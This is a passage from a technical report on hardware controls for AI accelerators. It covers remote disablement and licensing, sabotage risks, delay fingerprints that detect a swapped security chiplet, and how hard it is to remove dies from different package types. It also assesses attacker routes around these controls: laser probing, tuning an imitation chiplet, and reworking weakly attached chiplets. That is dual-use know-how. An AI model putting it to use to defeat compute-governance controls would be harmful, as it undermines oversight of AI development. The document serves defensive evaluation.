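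A faulty block can also stop a legitimate user. If each block had a one-in-a-billion chance per day of refusing by mistake, 100,000 accelerators with 10,000 blocks each would have about one such refusal a day. Training runs of that size may already stop about 80 times a day for other reasons, so one more stoppage would be tolerable. It would be worse if a block stopped adding numbers without reporting it, because this could corrupt a calculation and the operator might not notice for some time. The die should therefore warn its operator when the allowance is low and then halt in an orderly way, with the blocks as a fallback in case someone disables the orderly halt.

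A milder alternative is to slow the accelerator down. Ansari reports a licensing scheme from the research organisation RAND in which accelerators with expired licences fall back to 1 per cent of their performance. An honest owner could still find the fault and save data. But 100,000 unlicensed accelerators would together have the nominal performance of 1,000 licensed ones, which a government might consider too much.

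### Sabotage through the off-switch

Any mechanism that can stop an accelerator could also be used to sabotage it. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the authoriser's private key, every accelerator that depends on it would stop permanently once its allowance ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. But each additional copy could be stolen, and a thief with the key could issue unlimited licences. A public key built into the circuit can't be replaced after manufacture, so Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

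The authoriser could also refuse to sign. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disablement, because many states won't accept hardware that gives one party so much leverage over them. Several governments could share the decision. If five governments must all sign, any one of them can stop every accelerator by refusing. If three of the five signatures are enough, stopping the accelerators takes three refusals, and issuing an improper licence takes three governments colluding. Ansari notes that proposals to share this authority don't yet include detailed designs.

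Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might hide a backdoor in the security hardware, to disable accelerators at a chosen moment or to cause occasional errors that slow down AI development. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. What a saboteur could do depends on the enforcement point. A reset gate can only stop the die, whereas an interlock can alter the data that pass through it, and Petrie's blocks carry out part of the computation themselves. The designs that are hardest for an owner to bypass therefore also give a saboteur the most ways to interfere, so they have a greater need for independent audits.

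Flaws discovered after the accelerators are in use could be expensive, even if they are accidental. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the possible need to replace insecure AI chips among the disadvantages of built-in security features. Firmware can be updated, but a flaw in the circuits of the security blocks would remain for the life of the compute die.

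## Measuring the wires to detect a changed die

So far, the compute die has authenticated the security chiplet by its private key. It could also do so by measuring the wires between them. Random manufacturing variations make signals take slightly different times to cross different wires, and the pattern of these differences is a delay fingerprint. This fingerprint doesn't depend on a secret that an attacker could copy out of the chiplet. It could also expose a relay, even one only a few centimetres long, because the attacker's circuit would have to drive the wires in the chiplet's place.

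The main evidence that this works between dies comes from *Know Time to Die* (Deric and Holcomb, 2022), which describes a laboratory prototype on Xilinx (now AMD) FPGAs. Each FPGA has three dies on a silicon interposer. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that turns manufacturing variations into an identity.

### Timing a signal

Signals in the prototype took about 673 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to cross from one die to the next, and the useful differences between devices are only a few picoseconds. To measure them, the receiving die repeats the crossing many times and varies when it reads the wire.

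The sending die transmits a known, random-looking pattern of 0s and 1s. The receiving die generates the same pattern, which shows when a wire should change from 0 to 1. If the receiving die reads the wire before the change arrives, it gets a 0, which counts as an error; if it reads late enough, it gets a 1. Close to the moment of arrival, noise makes some readings wrong and others right. Deric and Holcomb define the delay as the reading time at which half of the readings are errors.

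The receiving die could move its reading time only in steps of 14.3 picoseconds, so the method estimates the 50 per cent point by interpolating between steps. In an example from the researchers' slides, the error rate at successive steps is 100, 87, 48, 12 and 0 per cent. The 50 per cent point lies (87 − 50) ÷ (87 − 48) = 0.95 of the way from the second step to the third, or 13.6 picoseconds after the second. Repeated measurements of a wire typically differed from that wire's average by only about half a picosecond.

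A single measured delay also depends on temperature and on the clock signal that sets the reading time. The design therefore subtracts the delays of two neighbouring wires that share a clock connection. If the measured delays are w₁ − c and w₂ − c, where c is the shared clock error, the difference is w₁ − w₂, so the error cancels. Each pair forms a cell. The prototype used 288 wires, so its fingerprint is a list of 144 differences.

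The circuit used about 0.3 per cent of the FPGA's logic and less than 2 per cent of the wires between the two dies. The method is fairly easy to add because common chiplet connections already have an adjustable clock at the receiving end. However, the wires can't carry ordinary data during a measurement, and a small security chiplet has limited room for them. Connecting it to eight compute dies with 288 wires each would take 2,304 wires. At the 500 to 1,000 wires per millimetre given in the slides, they would occupy 2.3 to 4.6 millimetres of the chiplet's edge, far more than short permission messages need.

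### Telling devices apart

To compare two fingerprints, Deric and Holcomb added up the absolute differences between them across all 144 cells. They measured 20 FPGAs in Amazon's cloud 100 times each, then made 10,000 random comparisons within devices and 10,000 between devices. The mean distance was 68.3 picoseconds within a device and 847.7 between devices. The largest distance within a device was 124.0 and the smallest between devices was 686.0, so the two groups were well separated.

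A die that uses the fingerprint needs a distance threshold above which it rejects its neighbour. Deric and Holcomb calculated that at 150.3 picoseconds, or about 1 picosecond per cell, false alarms and false acceptances would be equally likely, with a probability of 2.3 × 10⁻²⁴ each. That probability is too small to measure by counting errors, so they estimated it by fitting a normal distribution to each group of distances and extending the curves far beyond the data.

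The figure is doubtful for two reasons. First, the published mean of 68.1 picoseconds and standard deviation of 9.8 for the within-device curve give a false-alarm rate at this threshold of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, ten million times higher than stated. Second, the curve appears to underestimate how often large deviations occur. The observed maximum of 124.0 is 5.7 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution would produce a value that high about once in 170 million comparisons, but it occurred once in 10,000.

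The wide gap between the groups is better evidence, and it allows a more tolerant threshold. With a threshold of 405 picoseconds, midway between 124.0 and 686.0, the fitted curve gives a different device about a 1 in 20 billion chance of passing. Even if the true chance were a million times higher, an owner who swapped in a random chiplet would almost certainly fail the check.

### What a real swap would change

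These experiments compared different FPGAs instead of physically swapping a die. Two FPGAs differ in both measured dies and in the interposer, but in a real attack the compute die stays and only its neighbour changes. Detecting the swap would therefore depend on how much each part contributes to the fingerprint.

Deric and Holcomb investigated this by changing one thing at a time on the 20 devices. When they changed the route of the clock signal, the new fingerprints still correlated with the old ones at 0.869, which confirms that the subtraction removes most of the clock's influence. They then timed changes from 1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. The signal crosses the same wire, but different transistors drive it, and the correlation was only 0.054. Sending the signal in the opposite direction along the same wire gave 0.045. If the wires supplied most of the variation, both figures would have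 been close to 1, so most of it must come from the transistors at the two ends.

These correlations allow a rough estimate of how much a swap would change the fingerprint. If the two measurements have only the wire in common, the wire's share of the variance is about equal to the correlation, or 5 per cent. The distance between fingerprints grows with the square root of the share that changes. If the sending die supplies half of the variance, which nobody has measured, replacing it would produce a distance of about 847.7 × √0.5 = 600 picoseconds, which is easy to detect. Moving both original dies to a new interposer would produce only about 847.7 × √0.05 = 190 picoseconds, slightly above the published threshold and well below the tolerant one.

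The fingerprint should therefore detect a swapped security chiplet much more reliably than a swapped interposer. An owner might replace the interposer to insert a circuit between the original dies. That circuit would drive the wires with its own transistors, so the die could still detect it, but only on the wires the die measures. Those should include the wires that carry the permissions. The die should also check the average delay, because the subtraction removes any extra delay that is the same on every wire.

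A maker who is particularly worried about the interposer could add a fingerprint based on the wires. *Interconnect-Based PUF With Signature Uniqueness Enhancement* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes one that uses variations in how neighbouring wires disturb each other and needs as few transistors as possible.

### Probes and lasers

An attacker may want to read the wires without replacing anything. Deric and Holcomb estimate, but didn't test, that touching a wire with a fine probe would slow its signal by about 4 per cent, or 27 picoseconds. That delay is very large for one cell, but it would raise the typical total only from 68 to about 95, which is below the threshold. The die therefore needs a separate limit for each cell to detect a probe.

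A laser is much harder to detect. In *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques*, Deric, Mitard and colleagues (2024) read signals through the back of a die on the same FPGA model, using a microscope made to find faults in chips. The large transistors that drive the wires between dies were easier to read than circuits deeper inside. Even at full power, the laser slowed the signal by only 0.792 picoseconds, about as much as warming the die by one degree. Deric and colleagues concluded that delay sensors give too little protection against this attack.

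This may not matter much for binding, because authenticated permissions don't have to be secret. The laser would be more dangerous if one die sent the other an unprotected key. Deric and colleagues suggest combining the data with fresh random bits, because the laser has to average many repetitions of the same signal to get a clear reading.

### Sensing through the power supply or the interposer

A delay fingerprint requires direct wires between the two dies. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) instead uses the power network that all the dies in a package share. One die switches small circuits on and off at chosen frequencies, which draws current in pulses, and sensors on the same die record how the supply voltage responds. The response depends on the network's impedance (its resistance to changing currents), which is affected by everything connected to the network. The die compares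 the result with a stored reference.

In a laboratory prototype on another Xilinx FPGA, the sensors distinguished a design that used 129 wires between dies from one that used 133. They also detected a small malicious circuit on a neighbouring die, even when the circuit was inactive. But Monfared and colleagues made all these changes by reprogramming the FPGA, without altering the package. They didn't test the swap that matters most here, between two genuine security chiplets with identical circuits. The sensors would have to distinguish those chiplets by manufacturing variations alone, and the experiments don't show whether these variations are large enough.

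*InterPUF* puts the fingerprint into the interposer. The interposer contains switches that can send signals along different routes. A circuit records which of two similar routes is faster, and each comparison gives one bit of the fingerprint. This design could recognise a changed interposer, which the Xilinx prototype would do poorly. However, InterPUF identifies each chiplet by secret data stored inside it, so someone who extracted those data could still build an imitation chiplet.

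The evidence for InterPUF's fingerprint is a simulation of five synthetic chips, in which repeated readings agreed on 98.2 per cent of the bits. The design hashes the fingerprint, so a single wrong bit changes the whole hash. If each of 256 bits were right 98.2 per cent of the time, all of them would be right in only about 1 per cent of readings. InterPUF repeats its measurements and discards unstable bits to avoid this problem. Tests on real silicon are needed to show whether that is enough, and its developers haven't yet built a prototype.

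### False alarms in a fleet

If a fingerprint check wrongly rejects a genuine chiplet, it stops an honest owner's accelerator. Suppose each accelerator in the earlier fleet of 100,000 has eight compute dies, and each die checks its connection to the security chiplet once a day. That makes 800,000 checks a day, or 292 million a year. The expected number of false alarms depends almost entirely on which estimate of the error rate is used.

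| Basis of the rate at 150.3 picoseconds | Rate per check | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 2.3 × 10⁻²⁴ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Published mean and standard deviation | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Upper limit from 10,000 comparisons | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 88,000 |

The last row uses the standard rule that if n independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. None of the 10,000 comparisons within devices exceeded the threshold, so the rate could be as high as 0.03 per cent. The limit may be higher still, because the comparisons reused 2,000 measurements and so weren't fully independent. The true rate is probably far lower than 0.03 per cent, but the experiment can't show that it is low enough for a fleet.

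In the earlier example, this fleet lost 100 accelerators a year to failed security chiplets. To show that false alarms would be no more common than these failures, a maker would need about 8.8 million independent comparisons without an error. The maker could run these comparisons during production, when every package goes through a tester anyway.

Repeating a failed check helps if the cause is random noise. If the die rejects its neighbour only after three failures in a row, a false-alarm rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ falls to 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, and the fleet would have one false alarm in about 127 years. But heat and ageing can shift a fingerprint for hours or permanently, and then all three checks fail. If one connection in 10,000 drifted past the threshold over five years (an illustrative rate), 80 of the fleet's 800,000 connections would raise false alarms despite the retries.

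### Heat and ageing

Deric and Holcomb heated an FPGA from the inside by switching on thousands of circuits that only consumed power. Over a rise of 24.6 degrees Celsius, signals slowed by an average of 1 picosecond per degree, but individual wires ranged from 0.65 to 1.38. Subtraction cancels only the slowdown that both wires of a pair share. If the two wires differ by 0.2 picoseconds per degree, their cell shifts by 4.9 picoseconds over that rise, nearly as much as the average difference between two devices. Without a correction, distances between measurements of the same device approached those between different devices.

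To correct for temperature, the researchers recorded how sensitive each wire was to it and estimated the temperature from the average delay of all the wires. Comparisons between the coldest and hottest measurements were then only slightly worse than usual.

A large accelerator is a much harder case. According to *Pentimento* (2023), a study of ageing in Xilinx FPGAs, Amazon limits these devices to 85 watts, but an accelerator may use a kilowatt or more. Its temperature can also vary across the die. If one end of the connection were 20 degrees hotter than the other, a correction based on the average temperature would be wrong by 10 degrees at each end. The simplest remedy is to measure at boot, while the arithmetic units are still in reset and the die uses little power. For later checks, the accelerator would have to pause and perhaps cool down.

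There is less evidence on ageing. Deric and Holcomb held half the wires at 0 and half at 1 for about three hours between measurements, partly at 50 degrees, and saw no difference between the two groups, but three hours is very short for hardware that may run for five years. In the longer *Pentimento* experiments, connections with a delay of 1,000 picoseconds inside a new FPGA shifted by 1 to 2 picoseconds after 200 hours at 60 degrees. Those in older cloud FPGAs shifted by at most 0.2 picoseconds. These connections contain more switching transistors than a wire between dies, so they may age faster. But the shift in the new FPGA is at least as large as the threshold of 1 picosecond per cell.

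The difference between new and used devices suggests that the maker should run an accelerator for a while before recording its fingerprint. *ASCH-PUF* (2023) supports this with tests on two chips that use a different kind of fingerprint. Accelerated ageing made more bits unreliable over time, but more slowly when the researchers recorded the reference after some ageing. The die could also update its reference slightly after each successful check, since ageing, unlike a swap, changes the fingerprint gradually.

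### Recording the reference

The maker can record the fingerprint only after bonding, because the connection doesn't exist before then. MITRE's *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026), a patent granted to the American research organisation on 23 June, uses the first measurement as the baseline for later ones. MITRE also partly funded Deric and Holcomb's work. The patent doesn't show that anyone has built a product. In the claims of the original application, *Delay-Based PUF for Chiplet Interconnects* (2023), a die that finds a mismatch sends a notification. For binding, the die would also have to keep its arithmetic units in reset.

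Enrolment needs the same protection as pairing, because whoever controls the first measurement decides which neighbour the die will accept. InterPUF would have the assembler's test machine do the enrolment while a separate security device supervises and signs the log. An authorised repair would require a new enrolment, so someone with a stolen repair key could defeat the fingerprint as well as the pairing.

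With 10 bits for each of the 144 differences and 8 bits for the temperature sensitivity of each of the 288 wires, the reference takes 1,440 + 2,304 = 3,744 bits per compute die, compared with 256 for a hash of the partner's key. The die can't store just a hash of the fingerprint, because no two measurements are exactly alike. But it can keep the encrypted reference in ordinary memory and store a 256-bit hash of the reference in fuses to detect changes to it. If the die updates the reference as it ages, the reference needs a different protection, such as a check value made with a secret key that never leaves the die.

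Engineers at MIT have found a way to avoid storing a reference. They made pairs of chips side by side on one wafer and created the same random pattern in both before cutting them apart (Tidwell, 2026, *MIT Pioneers Two-Chip Authentication to Secure Cryptographic Schemes*). The patterns in the prototype pairs matched at 98.4 per cent of positions. The method suits two chips from the same wafer, but a compute die and a security chiplet would usually come from different wafers and often from different fabrication processes. The shared pattern is also a secret that an attacker might read from either chip.

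### Who controls the measuring die

Deric and Holcomb assume that the measuring die is trustworthy. In an accelerator, the measuring die has to be the compute die, since the owner might replace the security chiplet. The compute die should make the comparison in fixed circuits rather than firmware, because an owner who could change the firmware could make every comparison succeed. The fingerprint adds no protection against an owner who can alter those circuits, because that owner could also alter the enforcement point, which is on the same die.

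The die should also reveal as little as possible about each comparison. An imitation chiplet can send the test pattern, which is public, but it must also match the original's delays to within about a picosecond per cell. If the compute die reported the exact distance after every attempt, an attacker with an adjustable imitation could change the delay on one wire at a time and see whether the match improved. Reporting only success or failure and limiting the number of attempts makes this tuning much harder.

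## How hard it is to remove or replace a die in each kind of package

An owner who wants to relay the security chiplet's messages or replace it has to reach its electrical contacts without ruining the compute dies. If the dies are paired, the original chiplet usually has to keep working too. How hard it is to separate the chiplet from the compute dies without damaging either depends mainly on how the maker joined them.

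Most of the evidence comes from manufacturing. When a die in a package fails a test, the maker may be able to replace it, which the industry calls rework.

### Five ways to attach a die

One useful measure is the pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring connections. *Heterogenous Integration in High Volume* (Lambert, 2025) gives AMD's pitches as under 1,000 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) between a package and the board, under 150 between a die and an organic substrate, under 40 on an interposer and under 9 in a hybrid-bonded stack. At those limits, a full grid under a chiplet 5 millimetres square has 25 connections on a board, about 1,100 on a substrate, 15,600 on an interposer and 309,000 in a stack. For other designs, *HexaMesh* (2022), a study of chiplet layouts, gives generally coarser pitches of 150 to 200 micrometres for substrates and 30 to 60 for interposers.

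Commercial packages have no common architecture, according to slides from NASA's electronic parts programme, which list twelve families from seven makers. The table groups them by the kind of joint that holds the die.

| Attachment | Pitch (micrometres) | Joint and filling | What else removal stresses | Published rework yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chip on the board | Up to 1,000 | Solder balls, sometimes with resin | Nearby parts and the board's contacts | No figure for accelerators |
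| Die on an organic substrate | 120–200 | Solder bumps with resin | Substrate wiring and nearby dies | No figure once the resin has hardened |
| Die on a silicon interposer | 30–73 | Small solder bumps with resin, often plastic mould | Thin interposer and the dies alongside | 80–99% for similar joints in particle detectors, before final assembly |
| Dies joined by an embedded bridge | 45 in a current product | Solder bumps of several sizes, usually with resin | Bridge, substrate and the die at the other end | No figure |
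| Hybrid-bonded stack | Under 9 | Direct copper and insulator bond | Both bonded dies | 95–100% before final heating, according to a seller of the process |

### A separate chip on the board

A security chip on the circuit board, like the external root of trust on NVIDIA's boards, is the easiest to replace. Technicians routinely remove and refit such parts. Underfill, a resin that hardens in the gap beneath a part, makes the work harder. SMT007 Magazine (2026), a trade publication for board assembly, generally advises against heating underfilled parts to remove them, because the resin can soften and neighbouring parts can shift. Other methods destroy the part but leave its place on the board usable, so an attacker can use them only if the old chip is no longer needed.

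The chipmaker Microchip tells customers not to reuse one type of small chip in a finished product after removing it from a board. An attacker might accept the lower reliability of a reused chip.

China has a busy repair trade for accelerators, partly because NVIDIA can't legally repair or replace restricted ones there. About a dozen small companies offer repairs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One repairs up to 500 accelerators a month and charges $1,400 to $2,800 for each. Another can handle up to 200 a month and charges about 10 per cent of the original selling price. At full capacity, those two companies would repair 8,400 accelerators a year.

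These fees are low compared with the price of a replacement. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* gives black-market prices of $45,000 to $53,000 for an H100 and $20,000 to $30,000 for the older A100. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that the price of five-year-old A100 servers in China had tripled by June 2026, to as much as $82,000.

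The repair companies test software, mend fans, diagnose and repair faults in circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts. It is unclear what the memory repairs involve. On gaming cards, which one of the companies has repaired for 15 years, the memory chips are separate parts on the board. In an A100 or H100, the memory stacks are inside the package, and BNN Bloomberg doesn't report that anyone has replaced one. The trade is therefore evidence that skilled board repair is available and cheap, but not that anyone works on the dies inside a package. These companies would be obvious candidates to try it.

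### A die on an organic substrate

Inside the package, underfill is the main obstacle, and makers add it for reliability rather than security. Silicon expands by about 2.5 parts per million for each degree Celsius and an organic substrate by 17 to 20, according to Cloutier, Danovitch and Foisy, in *Electrically Testing Non-underfilled Flip Chip Assemblies*, a study by the Université de Sherbrooke and IBM. Suppose a die 20 millimetres wide cools from 217 degrees, where common lead-free solder melts, to 25 degrees. If nothing held the two materials together, a point at the die's edge, 10 millimetres from the centre, would shift relative to the substrate by

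10,000 micrometres × (17 − 2.5) × 10⁻⁶ × 192 = 28 micrometres.

The solder joints in the study were only about 60 micrometres tall, so a movement of that size would strain them badly. Underfill spreads the strain by gluing the whole surface of the die to the substrate, but it also makes removing a die "arduous if not impossible", according to Cloutier and colleagues.

Older computers used ceramic substrates, which expand by only about 6 parts per million per degree, so their makers could leave out the underfill, and they replaced dies successfully. Their success doesn't show that die replacement is a solved problem for an accelerator on an organic substrate.

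### A die on a silicon interposer

A silicon interposer expands at the same rate as the dies on it, but the joints are smaller and the dies closer together. Suh and Riendeau (2021) explain in *2.5/3D Packaging Technology Challenges for Space Components* that at coarse pitches, makers melt all the solder at once in an oven over a few minutes. Below about 100 micrometres, they prefer to press and heat each die separately for a few seconds, which places it more accurately. Oven bonding is still possible at fine pitches with enough engineering, and Xilinx appears to have used it at 45 micrometres.

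*Extremely Large 3.5D Heterogeneous Integration for the Next-Generation Packaging Technology*, by Lee, Nam and colleagues, describes a Samsung test package that shows how crowded an interposer can be. The package has three large dies, three small chiplets and twelve memory stacks, with gaps of 60 micrometres between them, on an interposer 110 micrometres thick. Each small chiplet measures 8.4 by 6 millimetres, perhaps a plausible size for a large security chiplet, and has about 11,000 bumps. Underfill flows beneath the dies and up into the gaps. The maker then surrounds everything with plastic mould and grinds it down to expose the backs of the dies for cooling.

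Removing one of those chiplets requires breaking resin that also supports its neighbours. Heat is also a problem, because the solder under the neighbouring dies melts at about the same temperature as the solder under the chiplet, and a large package bends when heated. At 240 degrees, the moulded module that Lee and colleagues measured warped by 135 micrometres, about twice the height of the joints that connect it to the substrate.

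In *Methods to Enable Fault Isolation on 2.5D Molded Interposer Packages* (2021), Hunt, Bader and colleagues at the chip maker GlobalFoundries say it is difficult to remove the mould without damaging the metal on the interposer, and they developed a special process to do it. They only wanted to find a defect, so they didn't need the package to work afterwards, as an attacker would.

The closest published rework yields come from particle physics. The ATLAS and CMS experiments at CERN use modules in which many readout chips sit side by side on one silicon sensor, mechanically similar to dies on an interposer. Bumps join the chips to the sensor, at a pitch of 50 micrometres in ATLAS. When a readout chip was bad, the module's supplier removed it and bonded another. The review *Pixel Detectors* reports that this succeeded 99 per cent of the time with solder and 80 per cent with indium, a soft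 metal whose flatter bumps tolerate less dirt. *The ATLAS pixel detector* gives an average of 90 per cent for the two suppliers.

CMS had a similar result. *Building CMS Pixel Barrel Detectur Modules* reports that 60 of 71 replacement chips (85 per cent) were good, though with so few trials the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 91 per cent. Each replacement chip had either fewer than 12 bad bumps or about 1,000. For a later version of the detector, *The CMS Phase-1 Pixel Detector Upgrade* (2020) reports that production yield had reached 85 per cent and that rework raised it above 90. If 15 per cent of modules were failing before rework, rework fixed at least a third of them.

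These figures suggest that a fine pitch alone doesn't prevent replacement. But the physicists worked on bare modules, with purpose-built equipment and full knowledge of the design. *Development of an Indium Bump Bond Process for Silicon Pixel Detectors* notes that the team could not repair a module after gluing it to its base plate. An accelerator on sale has gone through several such steps, so its rework yield is probably far lower.

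### Dies joined by an embedded bridge

A package with bridges has fine bumps where a die overlaps a bridge and coarser ones elsewhere. One of Intel's test packages combined bump pitches of 110, 55 and 36 micrometres, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026). A replacement die has to line up with all of them at once. Removing the old die strains its joints to the bridge, which sits inside the substrate and also connects to the die at the other end.

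Intel's Granite Rapids server processors use a bump pitch of 45 micrometres at the bridge. The company has validated 35 to 36 micrometres on a test package and is testing 25. Below that, Ahmad and colleagues expect short circuits and missing connections to become much more likely, because each bump contains so little solder. That would make it harder for the manufacturer to assemble the package, and even harder for an attacker to refit a die.

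A security chiplet might not benefit from any of this, however. It exchanges only short messages, so it may not need a bridge, and the designer could attach it to the organic substrate with coarse bumps. That would make it as easy to remove as any other die on an organic substrate, however advanced the rest of the package is. The same could be true on some of TSMC's interposers, which consist of organic layers with small silicon bridges set into them. A buyer who wants to know how well a package protects the chiplet should therefore ask how the chiplet itself is attached.

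### Hybrid-bonded stacks

In hybrid bonding, the maker polishes both surfaces extremely flat and presses them together at room temperature, so that the insulators on the two surfaces stick to each other. Heating then fuses the insulators and joins the copper contacts. After that, the dies can't be separated without damage, according to Adeia's *Reworkable Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes Enable Higher-Yield Semiconductor Integration*, and makers usually discard the whole assembly if they find a defect.

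Hybrid bonding makes the strongest joint of the five and is becoming more common in accelerators. AMD's MI300 series combines it with a silicon interposer. TrendForce, a market research company, reports investors' estimates that TSMC's capacity for this kind of stacking will reach 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and double again in 2027. Memory stacks are adopting it more slowly. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* reports that the current generation, HBM4, still uses small solder bumps between its layers, and that the industry expects hybrid bonding to arrive with HBM5.

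### The manufacturer's rework window

Makers would like to replace faulty dies because a single one can ruin an expensive package. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chiplet systems, includes an example with 16 dies of 50 square millimetres each. At its lower defect rate of 0.005 per square millimetre, a die has 0.25 defects on average. If defects fall at random, about 78 per cent of dies have none, and less than 2 per cent of packages assembled from untested dies would be fault-free (0.78¹⁶). Wafer testing removes most bad dies, but some get through and assembly damages others.

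The rework window is the time between the first electrical test of the assembled dies and the step that fixes them permanently. The simplest way to create this window is to test the dies before adding underfill. This is risky because the test equipment presses on unsupported joints. Cloutier and colleagues found that pressing straight down did little harm, but when they tilted the load by about 3.5 degrees, some joints under a small die collapsed to 26 micrometres while others stretched to 76.

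*Multi-chip Module With Rework Capability*, a patent application by IBM engineers (Gaynes, Gelorme and Nah, 2016), describes an underfill with two hardening agents that supports the joints during testing. The first agent works at a lower temperature and hardens the resin by about 30 per cent, which is enough to protect the joints but still lets the maker remove a die. The maker tests the package, replaces any faulty dies and tests again. More heat then activates the second agent, which finishes hardening the resin, and after that the dies can no longer be replaced.

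This method suits underfill that hardens slowly. Many fine-pitch packages instead use a paste or film that the maker applies before bonding. According to NASA's slides, ordinary underfill takes tens of minutes to hours to harden, but the paste or film takes only a few seconds, so there is little chance to stop it partway.

Adeia removes hybrid-bonded dies before the final heating, while the bond is still fairly weak. It has removed dies of many sizes and thicknesses this way without damaging them or the surface below. Removal is possible for up to seven days at room temperature and for a month or more at −20 degrees, because cold slows the strengthening of the bond. After a replacement, 95 to 100 per cent of the test structures worked, about the same as after a first bonding. Adeia sells this technology, and its brochure doesn't give the number of attempts or any results from a commercial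 product.

Neither method applies to a finished accelerator, in which the underfill has hardened completely or the maker has already heated the bond. If anything, they are evidence that finished packages are hard to take apart, since nobody would need a special window if a maker could easily replace a die later. That evidence is slightly biased, because a patent applicant and a company selling a solution both have reason to describe the old problem as severe.

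During the window, a dishonest assembler in the factory could swap the security chiplet with a good chance of success, and the pairing checks would have to detect the swap. With Adeia's cold storage, the window could last weeks. Packages stolen during this time are also much easier to take apart than finished ones.

### Rework after sale

No public source appears to give a success rate for replacing a die inside a finished accelerator after sale. This gap affects every kind of package in the table except the separate chip on the board. Without that data, nobody outside the companies concerned can reliably quantify the protection a package provides.

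The data could be missing because the work is nearly impossible. It could also be missing because there has been little demand for the work, since an honest owner with a broken accelerator can usually get a new one under warranty, or because anyone who had replaced dies in restricted accelerators would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

Makers' opinions may also understate what attackers can do, because a maker needs a reworked package to last for years and will reject one with visible damage. In the Samsung test, 27 of 30 packages had cracked underfill after 1,000 cycles between −40 and 125 degrees, which a maker would count as a failure. But the cracks hadn't reached the joints, and the packages still passed their electrical test. An attacker might accept an accelerator in that condition if it ran for a year.

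There is also some evidence that outsiders can do delicate work on a commercial accelerator. Ahmad and colleagues report that Microsoft cooled an NVIDIA GH200 by running liquid through channels etched into its processor's silicon, and that the accelerator then completed four weeks of tests. But the channels are on the back of the die, and making them doesn't require undoing the joints underneath.

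Makers could fill the gap by paying an independent laboratory to attempt replacements and publishing the results. If 30 attempts all failed, the true success rate would be below about 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The laboratory could use test packages like Samsung's instead of real accelerators, because they have the same mechanical properties. These packages contain dummy dies that only show whether each connection is intact. Even if the laboratory rarely succeeded, a better-equipped attacker might succeed more often.

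### At the edge, underneath or in the wiring

The position of the security function can matter as much as the type of joint. A chiplet at the edge of an interposer is the most exposed, because an attacker can reach it from above and has to work around neighbours on only two or three sides. In a package like Samsung's, about 11,000 joints hold such a chiplet in place. A security chiplet with few signals could have far fewer joints, so an attacker would have fewer to remake.

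A chiplet beneath a compute die is much better protected, because an attacker has to remove the compute die, the part worth keeping, to reach it. AMD's MI350 accelerators already have this structure, although AMD uses it for performance and cost. AMD describes eight compute dies stacked on two larger I/O dies, which contain a large cache and handle memory and communication. Wccftech's *AMD Instinct MI350 GPU* reports that each I/O die carries four compute dies and that the assembly sits on a silicon interposer beside eight memory stacks.

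Suppose a designer put the security function in one of those I/O dies. To replace it, an attacker would have to separate four compute dies, which provide half of the accelerator's computing power, and bond them to another I/O die. If each transfer succeeded 85 per cent of the time, as the CMS chip replacements did, all four dies would survive about half the time (0.85⁴ = 52 per cent). This estimate is very generous to the attacker, because the CMS chips had soft metal bumps, while the MI350 builds on the packaging of the MI300, which uses hybrid bonding.

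The security function could also have its own small die under the compute die. AMD sells Ryzen 9000X3D processors with a cache die beneath the processor die, so the arrangement is practical in mass production. But the compute die would then get its power and signals through the security die, which would have to be more complicated than a chiplet at the edge. Stacking also rules out repair, so a failed security die would make the compute die above it permanently unusable.

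A position under the memory protects a die less than it seems to. The base die of an HBM stack is part of the stack, so an attacker can remove the whole stack from the edge of the interposer without taking it apart. The bumps under Samsung's memory stacks were also the coarsest on the interposer, at 73 micrometres. The protection depends on whether the compute die will work with a different stack. Ahmad and colleagues describe custom base dies from the chip designer Marvell that can hold the memory controller, monitoring functions and other logic, and they report that NVIDIA plans to use custom HBM in its Feynman generation. Even with a custom base die, the compute die would have to check the stack's identity to reject another of the same type.

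If the security function is in an active interposer, there is no separate security chiplet to remove. *HexaMesh* says such interposers can take over some power management from the chiplets. This would be useful for security because an accelerator can't run without power management. To replace Samsung's interposer, an attacker would have to move all 18 dies and stacks and remake more than 600,000 joints, about 60 times as many as for one small chiplet. An active bridge may be a compromise between a separate chiplet and an active interposer. Intel plans to add active circuits to its bridges, and TSMC is further ahead with its own version. To replace an active bridge, an attacker would have to lift the dies at both ends and dig the bridge out of the material around it.

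Each of these deeper positions also makes it harder for the maker to find and fix a fault before sale. None of them protects the enforcement point, which an attacker might still reach through the exposed back of the compute die.

### Memory that came off easily

In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* claimed that Chinese companies were obtaining banned memory by desoldering it from packages, which seems to contradict the view that finished packages are hard to take apart. American rules prohibited exporting HBM stacks on their own to China, but allowed chips containing HBM if their computing performance was low enough. According to the report, a design company had Samsung's HBM2E packaged next to a cheap logic die and shipped the result to China, where buyers could recover the memory.

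SemiAnalysis infers that the packages were designed to be taken apart, with very weak solder that melts at a low temperature. It doesn't say how many stacks survived. If it is right, the case is weak evidence about ordinary accelerators, whose makers choose solder, underfill and mould to hold for years. The buyers also needed only the memory to survive and could throw away the logic die, whereas someone attacking a bound accelerator has to keep the compute dies, their memory and the wiring between them working.

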